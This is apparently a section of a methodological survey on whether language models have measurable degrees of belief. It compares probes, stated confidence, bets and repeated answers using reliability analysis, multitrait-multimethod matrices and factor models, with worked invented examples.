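Repeating the same prompt is easier, but it can't show how much the answers depend on the wording. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for probabilities five times, and 95% of its answers were identical every time, which would suggest almost perfect reliability if repetition were the only check.

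Reliability also has to come from the same scores as the correlations. The previous section recommended looking at true and false statements separately, so reliability has to be computed separately for each group too. Suppose a measure's scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.5 comes from the difference between true and false statements and 0.1 is noise. Its reliability is 0.90 over the whole list but only 0.80 within the true statements, where the variance falls to 0.5 and the noise is still 0.1.

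A measure that fails at this stage should be left out of the matrix, because it would only produce low correlations that look like evidence against the model having beliefs. For example, in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven small models gave a confidence of at least 95% on more than 87% of trials. Offering ten verbal categories instead of numbers didn't help, and it disrupted the models' performance on the questions.

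### Confidence scores under rewording

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tested ten ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers on 11 models. For each question, it varied only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". When the answer stayed the same, the confidence should have too. On two of the datasets, the standard deviation of the scores across instructions averaged between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method. Stated confidence was among the steadiest methods, at 0.01 and 0.02. A probe that reads the activations at the end of the answer was the least steady, at 0.11 and 0.08.

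It doesn't follow that stated confidence is more reliable. Reliability depends on how large the shifts are compared with the differences between statements:

reliability = 1 − (variance across rewordings / variance across statements)

Suppose nearly all the stated figures are close to 1, so they vary by only 0.02 across rewordings and 0.03 across statements. Their reliability is 1 − (0.02/0.03)², or 0.56. If the probe's scores vary by 0.11 across rewordings and 0.35 across statements, their reliability is 0.90. *Calibration Is Not Enough* also checked whether confidence changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. Stated confidence barely changed, so some of its steadiness across rewordings probably comes from the model reporting much the same number whatever the answer.

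A similar problem arises if we read *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) as evidence of reliability. Switching to a differently phrased question with a percentage scale changed its measures of overconfidence by less than 0.10 in four of five models. But these measures are averages over many questions, so they could stay the same even if the new wording completely changed how the questions rank by confidence.

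Rewording the question itself has larger effects. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) took two phrasings of each of 1,500 facts and sampled 16 answers to each phrasing from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of samples that gave the most common answer differed by 0.163 on average between the two phrasings. Stated confidence differed by only 0.025, but again most of the stated confidences were close to 1.

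They also tested nine other models on a smaller set of 35 facts, with about six phrasings each. The average spread across phrasings ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 for repeated answers and from 0.12 to 0.64 for stated confidence. Among the Llama models, the spread for repeated answers rose from 0.25 at 1 billion parameters to 0.63 at 70 billion, whereas *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that larger models were slightly steadier when only the instruction changed. The smallest models' answers may already vary so much under every phrasing that rewording shifts them less. The reliability test should reword the statement as well as the request.

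Scoring choices can matter as much as wording. In *Asking Is Not Enough*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with a token-probability score. They kept the request for stated confidence fixed, and the comparison still depended on how they calculated the score, including which answer text they scored. A researcher who uses the margin between "yes" and "no" should therefore fix the exact tokens and the formula before looking at any correlations.

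### Numbers that break the rules of probability

A model's probabilities can also contradict one another even when it gives the same answers every time. Andrews and Sarkar tested this by asking 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate conversation. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction changes each of the three numbers by about 0.011. Someone betting against the model at its own odds could guarantee a profit of the same size, about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, as with the two 60-cent tickets on Oslo. Economists and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

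The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For Mistral, at least one of the 14 probabilities for a stock would typically have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set consistent. The models differed far less in accuracy, but the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

For GPT-OSS-120B, the contradictions grew when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. They almost disappeared when the model gave all 14 probabilities in one reply. This is a reason to ask for each probability separately in a study of belief. When the model gives them together, it can make the numbers fit one another as it writes, so they may be a poor guide to what it would say in separate conversations.

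*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduces CoherenceBench, a set of tests for the same kind of problem. One test uses two-step questions, such as asking for the birthplace of a film's director. Naming the director makes the question easier, so the model's confidence should be at least as high as when it has to identify the director itself. With confidence taken from repeated answers, the Qwen model violated this rule on 31.0% of questions. With stated confidence it did so much less often, but only because nearly all the values were close to 1. Another test checks whether the probabilities of all the different answers to a question add up to 1. Because the stated values were so high, their total differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

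The 31.0% figure probably overestimates how often the model's beliefs were incoherent. If the model would give an answer 70% of the time in the long run, the share of 16 samples with that answer has a standard error of about 0.11, so some violations will occur by chance. Matta and colleagues argue that noise isn't the main cause, since the differences between phrasings grew slightly when they took more samples. But that result doesn't cover the two-step questions.

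The temperature of 0.5 that Matta and colleagues used for sampling can also make coherent beliefs appear to break the multiplication rule. Suppose a coherent model is 80% sure of each of a question's two steps and so 64% sure of the whole. With two possible answers each time, a temperature of 0.5 turns 80% into 94% and 64% into 76%. The two steps now imply 89% for the whole question, 13 points above the sampled 76%. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation may come from assuming that the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's belief in it.

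The researcher should ask the model for the probability of each statement and of its denial, then average the first number with 1 minus the second. The researcher should also report the gap between these two estimates. If the gap is often 0.2, the study can't reliably distinguish a degree of belief of 0.6 from one of 0.7.

### A worked matrix

The following matrix is invented. It covers three methods and two traits: whether a statement is true and whether most people say it is. The list has 1,000 statements, 250 for each combination of true or false and popular or unpopular. Before computing the correlations, the researcher subtracted each combination's average score from the scores in it, so the correlations can't come from shared accuracy about the facts or about public opinion.

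| | Stated: true | Stated: popular | Probe: true | Probe: popular | Bet: true | Bet: popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated: true | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Stated: popular | 0.55 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Probe: true | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.90) | | | |
| Probe: popular | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | (0.90) | | |
| Bet: true | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | (0.70) | |
| Bet: popular | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 | (0.70) |

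The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which replace the 1s that would otherwise fill the diagonal. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* advises that they should be high, and in this matrix each is higher than every correlation in its row and column. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for the rest of the table.

**Different measures of the same trait should correlate.** For truth, the correlations are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.40. For popular opinion, they are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.42. With 1,000 statements, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation runs from 0.35 to 0.45, so all six are clearly above zero. Whether 0.40 is high enough depends on the threshold the researcher set beforehand. For comparison, Tripathi, Arora and Chakrabarti (2025), in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes*, measured physical strain in 46 people and found same-trait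 correlations of only 0.149 to 0.243. They concluded that their methods had not shown convergent validity. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for 0.243 runs from about −0.05 to 0.50.

**These correlations should exceed those between measures that share neither trait nor method.** Correlations of the second kind are all 0.30, so the matrix passes this test. The stated probability that a statement is true agrees better with the truth probe than with the popularity probe. It wouldn't if the measures shared only a general reaction to familiar statements.

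**Correlations between different measures of the same trait should also exceed those between different traits measured by the same method.** The truth probe fails this harder test. It correlates at 0.65 with the popularity probe, but only 0.45 with stated probabilities of truth and 0.40 with bets on truth. The popularity probe has the same problem. Whatever the two probes share affects their scores more than the difference between what is true and what people say. For example, both might detect how natural a sentence sounds.

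Stated probabilities and bets do better, correlating at 0.60 for truth, which is higher than the 0.55 between the two kinds of stated probability and the 0.35 between the two kinds of bet. For popular opinion, they correlate at 0.55, which only equals the correlation between the two kinds of stated probability.

**The traits should be related in the same way whichever method measures them.** If truth is more closely related to popular opinion than to the user's opinion under one method, it should be under the others too. This matrix can't test the criterion because it has only two traits, which gives one relationship per method and no order to compare. The three traits proposed in the previous section would be enough.

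A single average can hide the source of a problem in a matrix. Here, most of the problem comes from the probe, but the averages suggest a general weakness. The six same-trait correlations average 0.49, and the three within-method correlations average 0.52.

### Correcting for unreliability

Dividing each observed correlation by the square root from the attenuation formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. For the three truth measures:

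| Pair | Observed | Divide by | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and probe | 0.45 | √(0.85 × 0.90) = 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Stated and bet | 0.60 | √(0.85 × 0.70) = 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Probe and bet | 0.40 | √(0.90 × 0.70) = 0.79 | 0.50 |

Noise considerably lowered the correlation between stated probabilities and bets, but it doesn't explain the probe's poor results. The probe is the most reliable of the three measures, so correcting for noise changes its correlations least. The correction also raises the correlation between the two probes from 0.65 to 0.72, still far above the probe's correlations with the other two measures, 0.51 and 0.50. For popular opinion, the correlation between stated probabilities and bets equaled the correlation between the two kinds of stated probability before the correction, but is higher after it, at 0.71 against 0.65.

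The correction assumes that the two measures' random errors are unrelated. If the errors are related, perhaps because both measures used the same ten rewordings, the corrected correlation will be too high and can exceed 1. The correction also widens the confidence interval. The interval for the observed correlation of 0.60 is 0.56 to 0.64, and after correction it is 0.72 to 0.83, or wider if the reliabilities are uncertain.

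Reducing noise is usually better than correcting for it. Language models don't get tired, so the researcher can offer four equivalent sets of bets instead of one. Averaging the four results raises reliability from 0.70 to 0.90, by the formula for averages, and the observed correlation with stated probabilities should rise from 0.60 to about 0.68 without correction.

### Models that separate trait from method

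The criteria show whether method variance is a problem but don't estimate how large it is. For that, psychologists use factor models, which treat each score as a sum of three parts:

score = *λ* × trait + *γ* × method + error

If every variable has a variance of 1 and the trait and method are unrelated, *λ*² is the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait and *γ*² is the share that comes from the method. (The model of Smolin and Wilder, with one hidden degree of belief per case, is a simpler relative of this.)

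We can work out a rough version by hand for the invented matrix. If the three methods are unrelated, two truth measures correlate only through the trait, and their correlation is the product of their two *λ*s. For stated probabilities, *λ*² is then 0.45 × 0.60 / 0.40, or 0.68. The same calculation gives a *λ*² of 0.30 for the probe and 0.53 for bets.

The correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method imply that the two traits correlate at about 0.6. That should produce a correlation of about 0.20 between the two probes, but they correlate at 0.65. If the method affects both probes equally, it accounts for the other 0.45.

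| Truth score | From the trait | From the method | Other repeatable variation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Probe | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Bet | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The "trait" is whatever the three truth measures share, which could include things other than belief. If familiar statements raised all six scores, this would appear in the fitted model as a correlation between the traits, not as an effect of the methods. The fit is also imperfect, with predicted correlations from 0.22 to 0.36 where the matrix has 0.30, and a formal test on 1,000 statements would probably reject the model.

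The assumption that the methods are unrelated is harder to defend. Stated probabilities and bets are both written replies to a prompt, so they may share response habits that don't affect a probe. But without this assumption, the model is not identified, meaning that it has more unknowns than the matrix can determine. Two traits and three methods provide 15 correlations, while the full model has 16 unknowns: six *λ*s, six *γ*s, one correlation between traits and three between methods.

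Adding traits and methods helps with the counting but may not solve the problem. Suppose every measure is equally good, so that all correlations for the same trait are 0.50, all those for the same method are 0.50, and all the others are 0.30. At least two very different explanations fit perfectly:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Variance from the method | 0.20 | 0.50 |
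| Correlation between traits | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods | 0 | 0.60 |

In explanation A, the scores mostly reflect the traits, and in explanation B they mostly reflect the methods. Under B, for example, two measures of the same trait correlate at 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50, as under A. Both explanations predict the same table, so testing more statements can't show which is right. Real measures are never exactly equal, but if they are nearly equal, many combinations of values fit almost equally well. The software searches for the best fit by repeatedly adjusting its estimates, so it may never settle on an answer, or it may settle on an impossible one, such as a negative variance.

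A researcher can avoid this problem by assuming that the methods are unrelated, or by leaving out the method factor for one reference method. Either choice changes what the trait means. If the reference method is the stated probability, then "belief" in the factor model in effect means what the stated probability measures.

Marsh and colleagues propose a way to avoid modeling trait and method as separate factors. The researcher treats each combination of trait and method as its own latent variable with several indicators, tests that measurement model, and then applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the correlations between the latent variables. These correlations are already corrected for unreliability. For bets on truth, the indicators could be four equivalent sets of bets. This approach seems the best default for language models, since extra indicators take little effort to produce.

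### Existing proposals for language models

Several researchers have suggested using such matrices to evaluate language models, but their proposals would need substantial changes for a study of belief. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine existing metrics into three dimensions: how unstable a model's outputs are, what position they take, and how wide a range of views they cover. These terms are useful, especially for separating the effects of paraphrasing from those of changing the language. But the paper's table pairs each method with only one dimension. Paraphrasing, for example, appears only under instability. A researcher would have to apply the same method to several traits to compute the correlations that exposed the problem with the probe in the invented matrix.

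They also exclude logic, arithmetic and code, because their approach requires small changes in text to cause only small changes in meaning. The same problem arises with statements of fact, since adding "not" to a sentence reverses whether it is true.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and computed correlations between the benchmarks' rankings of the models. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated that sharing a scoring format affected two benchmarks' correlation about twice as much as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). One social bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

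This is strong evidence that method variance matters for language models as well as for people. But Desai and colleagues note that benchmarks don't fit a fully crossed design, because nobody built them to measure every concept by every method. Each case in their analysis is also a model rather than a statement.

Besides risking the ecological fallacy, using models as cases can produce a factor that mostly reflects something other than belief. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that ordinary factor models of benchmark scores tend to produce a dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. His alternative includes size as an influence on capabilities, which in turn affect scores. A study of belief could measure familiarity and include it in the factor model in the same way, so that a factor labelled "belief" is less likely to mostly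 reflect familiarity.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* correlated its questionnaire scores with scores on a standard human personality questionnaire. Both are self-reports, so the methods are similar, and agreement between the scores would be closer to reliability than to validity.

### Pooling datasets of unequal difficulty

Researchers often combine datasets to get more statements, but this can create false agreement, just as mixing easy and hard statements does. Suppose a study pools an easy dataset and a hard one of equal size. Among the true statements, the probe's scores and the stated probabilities both average 0.9 in the easy set and 0.6 in the hard set. Within each set, both measures have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are uncorrelated. Each measure then has a variance of 0.01 within the sets and 0.0225 between them, so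 the correlation between the two measures in the pooled data is 0.0225/0.0325, or 0.69.

Pooling can also reverse a real relationship. For example, the two measures might correlate at 0.5 within each set while the probe averages 0.6 on the easy set and 0.9 on the hard one, perhaps because the hard set's sentences resemble the true sentences the probe was trained on. The pooled correlation would then be −0.54.

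*Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates a related effect. Each simulated question had its own difficulty and ten answers. Every answer's confidence score was the chance of answering that question correctly, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same score. Across all questions, the score still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83.

A real matrix changed considerably when its makers allowed for this kind of difference. *EviDial* (2026) covers nine symptoms of depression and five protocols for judging whether each symptom can be assessed. Different symptoms under the same protocol correlated at 0.309 on average. After subtracting each participant's average, the figure was −0.069, while the correlation for the same symptom across protocols fell only from 0.738 to 0.620. Much of the apparent link between symptoms had come from some participants having higher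 scores across the board. (Subtracting an average also pushes correlations down slightly by itself, because scores that must average zero can't all rise together.)

In *EviDial*, same-symptom correlations without the subtraction also differed by language. They were 0.84 in the Chinese data and 0.55 in the English data, so the combined figure of 0.738 describes neither very well.

It is safest to compute a separate matrix for each dataset and average the matrices only if they are similar. If the datasets are too small for that, the researcher can subtract each dataset's average from its scores, separately for true and false statements, before combining the datasets. Reliabilities need the same treatment because differences in difficulty between datasets inflate them too. Readers should check whether published comparisons corrected for these differences, including in the pooled correlation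 that Ghosh and colleagues report between different measures of confidence.

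## Do probes, stated confidence and repeated answers agree?

The three measures agree much less than expected if they all reflected the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues compared them on the same questions and found that stated confidence had almost no relationship with either a probe or the consistency of the model's answers. The probe and the repeated answers agreed moderately, but the researchers had trained the probe to predict how much those answers would vary. Other studies from 2026 found that probes were often more accurate than stated answers, but that is a separate finding and doesn't show what the model believes.

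Most of this research is about a model's confidence in its own answer rather than its degree of belief in a given statement, so it provides only indirect evidence about belief.

### The first comparisons

By 2023, researchers had noticed that probes were slightly better than models' own answers at telling true from false, and some concluded that the models were lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question, they compared the probability the model assigned to an answer as its next words with the probability from a linear probe trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

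Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three types. In "confabulation", the model puts a high probability on a wrong answer while the probe is uncertain. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They kept the quotation marks because they weren't claiming that the model intended anything. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

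"Deception" was rare except on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were right only 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each experiment and thought better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK. A bad prompt could therefore explain much of the apparent deception.

They attributed the probe's advantage largely to better calibration. The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model had seen none. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets of questions.

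Averaging the model's probability with the probe's gave better results than the probe alone in four of six cases. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and the average of the two 90.5%. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's answers and the probe drew on different pathways. But averaging two noisy measures of a single belief would also improve accuracy.

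*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of measure on eight open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. It separated the probability that a statement is true from the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. A trained probe (a small neural network) estimated both best. But the paper scored each measure against the facts, not against the other measures, so two measures could score equally well by being right about different statements.

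Mahaut and colleagues also found reasons to doubt that the probe always read a stable belief. They scored their probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance is 0.5 on a balanced list. When they applied the probes to a new dataset, the score fell by 0.15 to 0.31 but stayed above chance. For some facts, the probe's output also varied between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 0.5, which on a scale from 0 to 1 means switching between the two extremes.

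### Three measures on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including the largest both with and without instruction training. They used six sets of questions: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure subjects, deliberately difficult factual questions, grade-school arithmetic, easier mathematics, and harder mathematics. Each model answered 500 questions from each set, for a total of 30 combinations of model and question set. They registered five hypotheses in advance.

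| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Three ways of asking for confidence correlate at 0.60 or more | Refuted; the highest correlation was 0.247 |
| Repeated answers are the best calibrated, followed by probes and then stated confidence | Refuted; their calibration errors were nearly equal |
| Disagreements fall into types that depend on features of the question, whatever the model and task | Not supported |
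| Instruction training affects how well stated confidence matches the other measures | Untested, because the base model used almost only two confidence labels |
| Probes become useful at earlier layers for facts than for reasoning, and in larger models | Partly supported; they did so for facts, about 7% of the way through the model against 28%, but not in larger models |

The study can show only a limited amount about stated confidence, because its three measures of it agreed weakly at best. The models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and through a choice between answering and passing. The numbers correlated at 0.126 with the labels and −0.069 with the choices, and the labels correlated at 0.247 with the choices. Under the scoring described earlier, answering was worthwhile above a confidence of two-thirds, but the models passed 26.8% of the time when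 they stated a confidence of 90 or more.

A reliability of 0.126 would cap any correlation with stated confidence at about 0.35, according to the attenuation formula. Raw stated confidence and the probe correlated at 0.086. Correcting for the noise in stated confidence raises this to 0.086/0.35, or about 0.24. If the reliability is 0.247 instead, the cap is 0.50 and the corrected correlation is 0.17. Noise therefore explains part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. These corrections are rough because the three formats aren't strictly equivalent. The 0.086 figure is also pooled across tasks, so the correlation could be stronger on some of them.

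Ghosh and colleagues also report a pooled correlation of 0.83 between calibrated versions of the two measures, but they attribute most of it to differences in difficulty. They calibrated each measure separately for every combination of model and task, so that its scores matched how often the answers were correct. This can make two measures correlate strongly even if neither carries any information. On a task where the model gets 10% of the questions right, calibration would turn every score from such a measure into about 10%. On a task where it gets 50% right, every score would become about 50%. The two measures would then agree almost perfectly across the pooled questions, because their scores would depend only on the task. If the scores also varied randomly around those averages, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, they would still correlate at 0.83.

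The probe agrees moderately with the repeated answers, but a probe trained to predict a measure will tend to agree with it. The researchers labelled a question "inconsistent" if the semantic entropy of its ten sampled answers was above the median for that model and task, and trained the probe to predict this label from the model's activations before the model had written anything. The probe's success on new questions shows that these activations carry information about how much the answers will vary. Training the probe on whether answers were correct would have made its agreement with the repeated answers a fairer test.

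Such agreement might mean little, because the word-only classifier described earlier would also have agreed with the repeated answers. That classifier had no access to the model's activations, but it learned from the same labels and matched or beat the earliest useful probe in 9 of 11 factual cases.

The probes do seem to pick up more than the wording of the questions. At its best layer, the probe beat the word-only classifier in all 11 cases, by about 0.07 in AUROC on average. That lead is somewhat inflated, because the best of 21 layers was picked using the same 100 or so questions. The arithmetic problems are more convincing, because their wording was less useful for predicting how consistent the answers would be. On those problems, the word-only classifier had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.63, while the probe reached between 0.68 and 0.75.

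Ghosh and colleagues also sorted disagreements into types, as Liu and colleagues had done. Of 842 questions, 86 combined low stated confidence with consistent answers, and only 9 combined high stated confidence with inconsistent ones. Hardly any question could count as overconfident, because calibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded the 0.5 cutoff. This makes the models look underconfident, although the average difference between the two measures, calculated without the cutoff, was close to zero.

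### How far the result extends

Stated confidence does much better in some other studies. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families the same 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models sometimes repeated the same mistake in every sample. This reverses the ranking that Ghosh and colleagues found, but the AUROCs are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors.

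Steadier stated confidence may partly explain the difference. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence, the number changed by only 0.043 to 0.084 on average. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that larger models' confidence depended less on how the researcher asked for it. The correlations from small Qwen models may therefore be a poor guide to larger models.

Even the largest models can state confidence that is a poor guide to which of their answers are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a task about guessing an author's age. Average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across the models. Only Claude Fable 5's confidence had a clear positive correlation with correctness, and it was just 0.12. DeepSeek V4's confidence had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, which left little variation to compare with other measures.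 If a study pooled answers from such models, its correlations would largely reflect differences between the models.

Token probabilities, like probes, can disagree with stated confidence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compared two models' stated confidence in their translations with the probabilities they gave to the words they wrote. The two kinds of measure performed about equally well but had little or no correlation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that, on a ten-option exam, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.29 to 0.58 higher than that of token probabilities for every instruction-trained model it tested.

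Stated confidence may also have its own representation inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a finding by Miao and Ungar that linear probes can read both calibration and stated confidence from a model's activations, but that their directions are perpendicular. If so, a probe for whether an answer is correct needn't agree with the model's stated confidence, even if both probes work perfectly.

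### Four cases where probes and answers part

Four studies from 2026 show different ways a probe can outperform a model's own answers. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*) studied forecasts of news events. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*) inserted errors into chains of arithmetic. Villuri and colleagues used the logic and maze tasks described earlier. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*) had models play games with hidden information.

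| Study | What the probe predicts | What the model reports | Same target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | Whether the forecast will prove correct | The probability that its forecast is correct | Yes |
| Goel and colleagues | Whether an earlier step contains an inserted error | Confidence in its answer | No |
| Villuri and colleagues | Whether a conclusion follows from its premises | "Yes" or "no" to that question | Yes |
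| Sobotka and colleagues | A hidden fact, such as an opponent's card | Its own estimate of that fact | Yes |

The researchers trained the probes on the right answers, except for one target in the strategic games. A successful probe can extract those answers from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses the same information. The studies differ in how much evidence they provide that it does.

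Eternis-Forecaster 8B is trained to forecast events. It reads news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability. Sarfati and colleagues' probe and the stated probability separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was much better calibrated than the stated probability. Answers that the model gave a probability of about 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right only 44% of the time.

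The researchers had fitted the probe to the outcomes of thousands of forecasts, so the probe's better calibration doesn't show that the model knew something it failed to say. They could have corrected the stated probabilities in the same way. When they did so in a separate test on mathematics, using a model trained to report calibrated confidence, the corrected figures had a slightly smaller calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe was still better at ranking the answers.

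Equal AUROCs also don't show that the two measures agree. Suppose that 37% of forecasts are right, as in one of Sarfati and colleagues' tests, and that each measure's scores follow one bell curve for right forecasts and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.757 then puts the centres about one standard deviation apart. Two measures with this AUROC would correlate at about 0.18 if they shared nothing except this accuracy, and at 1 if they were versions of the same measure.

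Sarfati and colleagues provide better evidence of agreement by changing the prompt. They removed a news article or added a false one, then measured how far the probe and the stated probability moved. Across 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two shifts correlated at 0.565, and the shifts went in the same direction 83.6% of the time. Comparing each question with itself controls for its difficulty. In 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

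The correlation of 0.565 may still be too high, because it pools removals with insertions. Most inserted false articles moved the forecast a lot, while removing one real article often did little, so some of the correlation could come from the difference between the two kinds of change. The probe could also be picking up a probability that the model had already written in its reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence on two other models, then repeated the comparison without the cases affected by this kind of leak. The probe's advantage in ranking answers remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but not for GLM-4.7-Flash.

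These results make it plausible that the probe measures something connected to the forecast. But the new evidence could have changed the probe's output and the stated probability through separate mechanisms. To show that the model uses what the probe measures, researchers would have to change the activations directly, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does.

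**Corrupted arithmetic.** Goel and colleagues wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to one step with a wrong one, as if the model had made the mistake itself. They tested five setups of Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A probe could tell corrupted from correct chains with AUROCs of at least 0.985, and above 0.91 for kinds of error missing from its training data, but the models almost never expressed doubt. Goel and colleagues also say that stated confidence collapsed to two extreme values, which had similar error rates.

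They describe this as the model knowing something without saying it. But the probe tested whether the first step was correct, while the stated confidence was about the final answer, so the two could disagree even if both measures worked perfectly. A model might detect a mistake in the first step and still report high confidence in its final answer, or report low confidence for some other reason. Asking the model whether the first step was correct would be a fairer comparison.

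Some of the probe's success may also come from the text itself. In one test on Qwen2.5 3B, Goel and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt before the first layer. This average reflects only which tokens the prompt contains, but a probe on it still had an AUROC of about 0.91. A number ten times too large, or a wrong unit, can stand out without any arithmetic. The probe at the last token is more convincing, because its AUROC was exactly 0.5 before the first layer and improved as the model processed the prompt.

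Goel and colleagues' main evidence that the models don't use this information is that the probe couldn't predict which errors would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. However, they counted an error as harmful only if the model got the problem right without it, and in the standard setups the models solved just 23% to 31% of the clean problems. Most of the errors counted as harmless were therefore in problems the models would have got wrong anyway. The probe also flagged almost every corrupted chain, which left little variation in its scores for predicting anything else.

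Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the corrupted step. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of the chains instead of 96% to 100%, but accuracy didn't improve to match. This is also weak evidence, because the errors had lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points. They are right to claim only that the information is decodable, not that it affects the answers.

Villuri and colleagues' smallest model answered "YES" to every conclusion, although both a probe and the model's margin between "YES" and "NO" could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A researcher who tried to correlate the probe with answer consistency could not compute a correlation, because the answers never varied. Yet most of the information the probe detected had reached the scores from which the model picks its answer.

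The main problem was that the model's threshold for answering "YES" was too low. Villuri and colleagues used other logical structures to choose one fixed number, then subtracted it from every margin, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 in this model, 0.010 in one with 4 billion parameters and 0.008 in one with 8 billion. Comparing the probe only with written answers would have made the disagreement look much larger.

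If a probe works and the margin doesn't, the information is present in the model but doesn't reach the output. If neither works, the information may be absent. Villuri and colleagues found that neither worked well on the maze task when the ant took four to six steps, with AUROCs of 0.581 for the probe and 0.538 for the margin. With two or three steps, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587, so the model had apparently worked out part of the answer, but less of it reached the output.

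Of the four studies, this one gives the best reason to think that a probe and an answer draw on the same information, though Villuri and colleagues didn't test this by changing the activations. It is less clear that the remaining disagreements show hidden knowledge. The model with 4 billion parameters gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe classified 63.4% of those conclusions correctly. The model may have held the right verdict and failed to report it. But the researchers trained the probe to predict the correct verdict rather than the model's answer, so it will sometimes be right when the model is actually mistaken. Some of the 82 answers may also have been close calls that a slightly different reading of the same activations would reverse.

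Sobotka and colleagues had larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, play strategic games. These were simple two-player games with repeated rounds, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word. For each game, the researchers trained probes to predict hidden facts and separately asked the model about the same facts. The probes were more accurate for four of the five targets: an opponent's strategy, the best strategies for both players, an opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon. The model's answers were more accurate for the secret word, where the researchers couldn't use an ordinary trained probe.

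Sobotka and colleagues define an "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover, and they say that the model may not use it. They also tested whether a similar predictor could do as well using only the information in the prompt. It came close for the opponent's strategy, which one can estimate by counting past moves, but stayed near chance for the best strategies. The probe for the best strategies was therefore recovering something that the model had computed.

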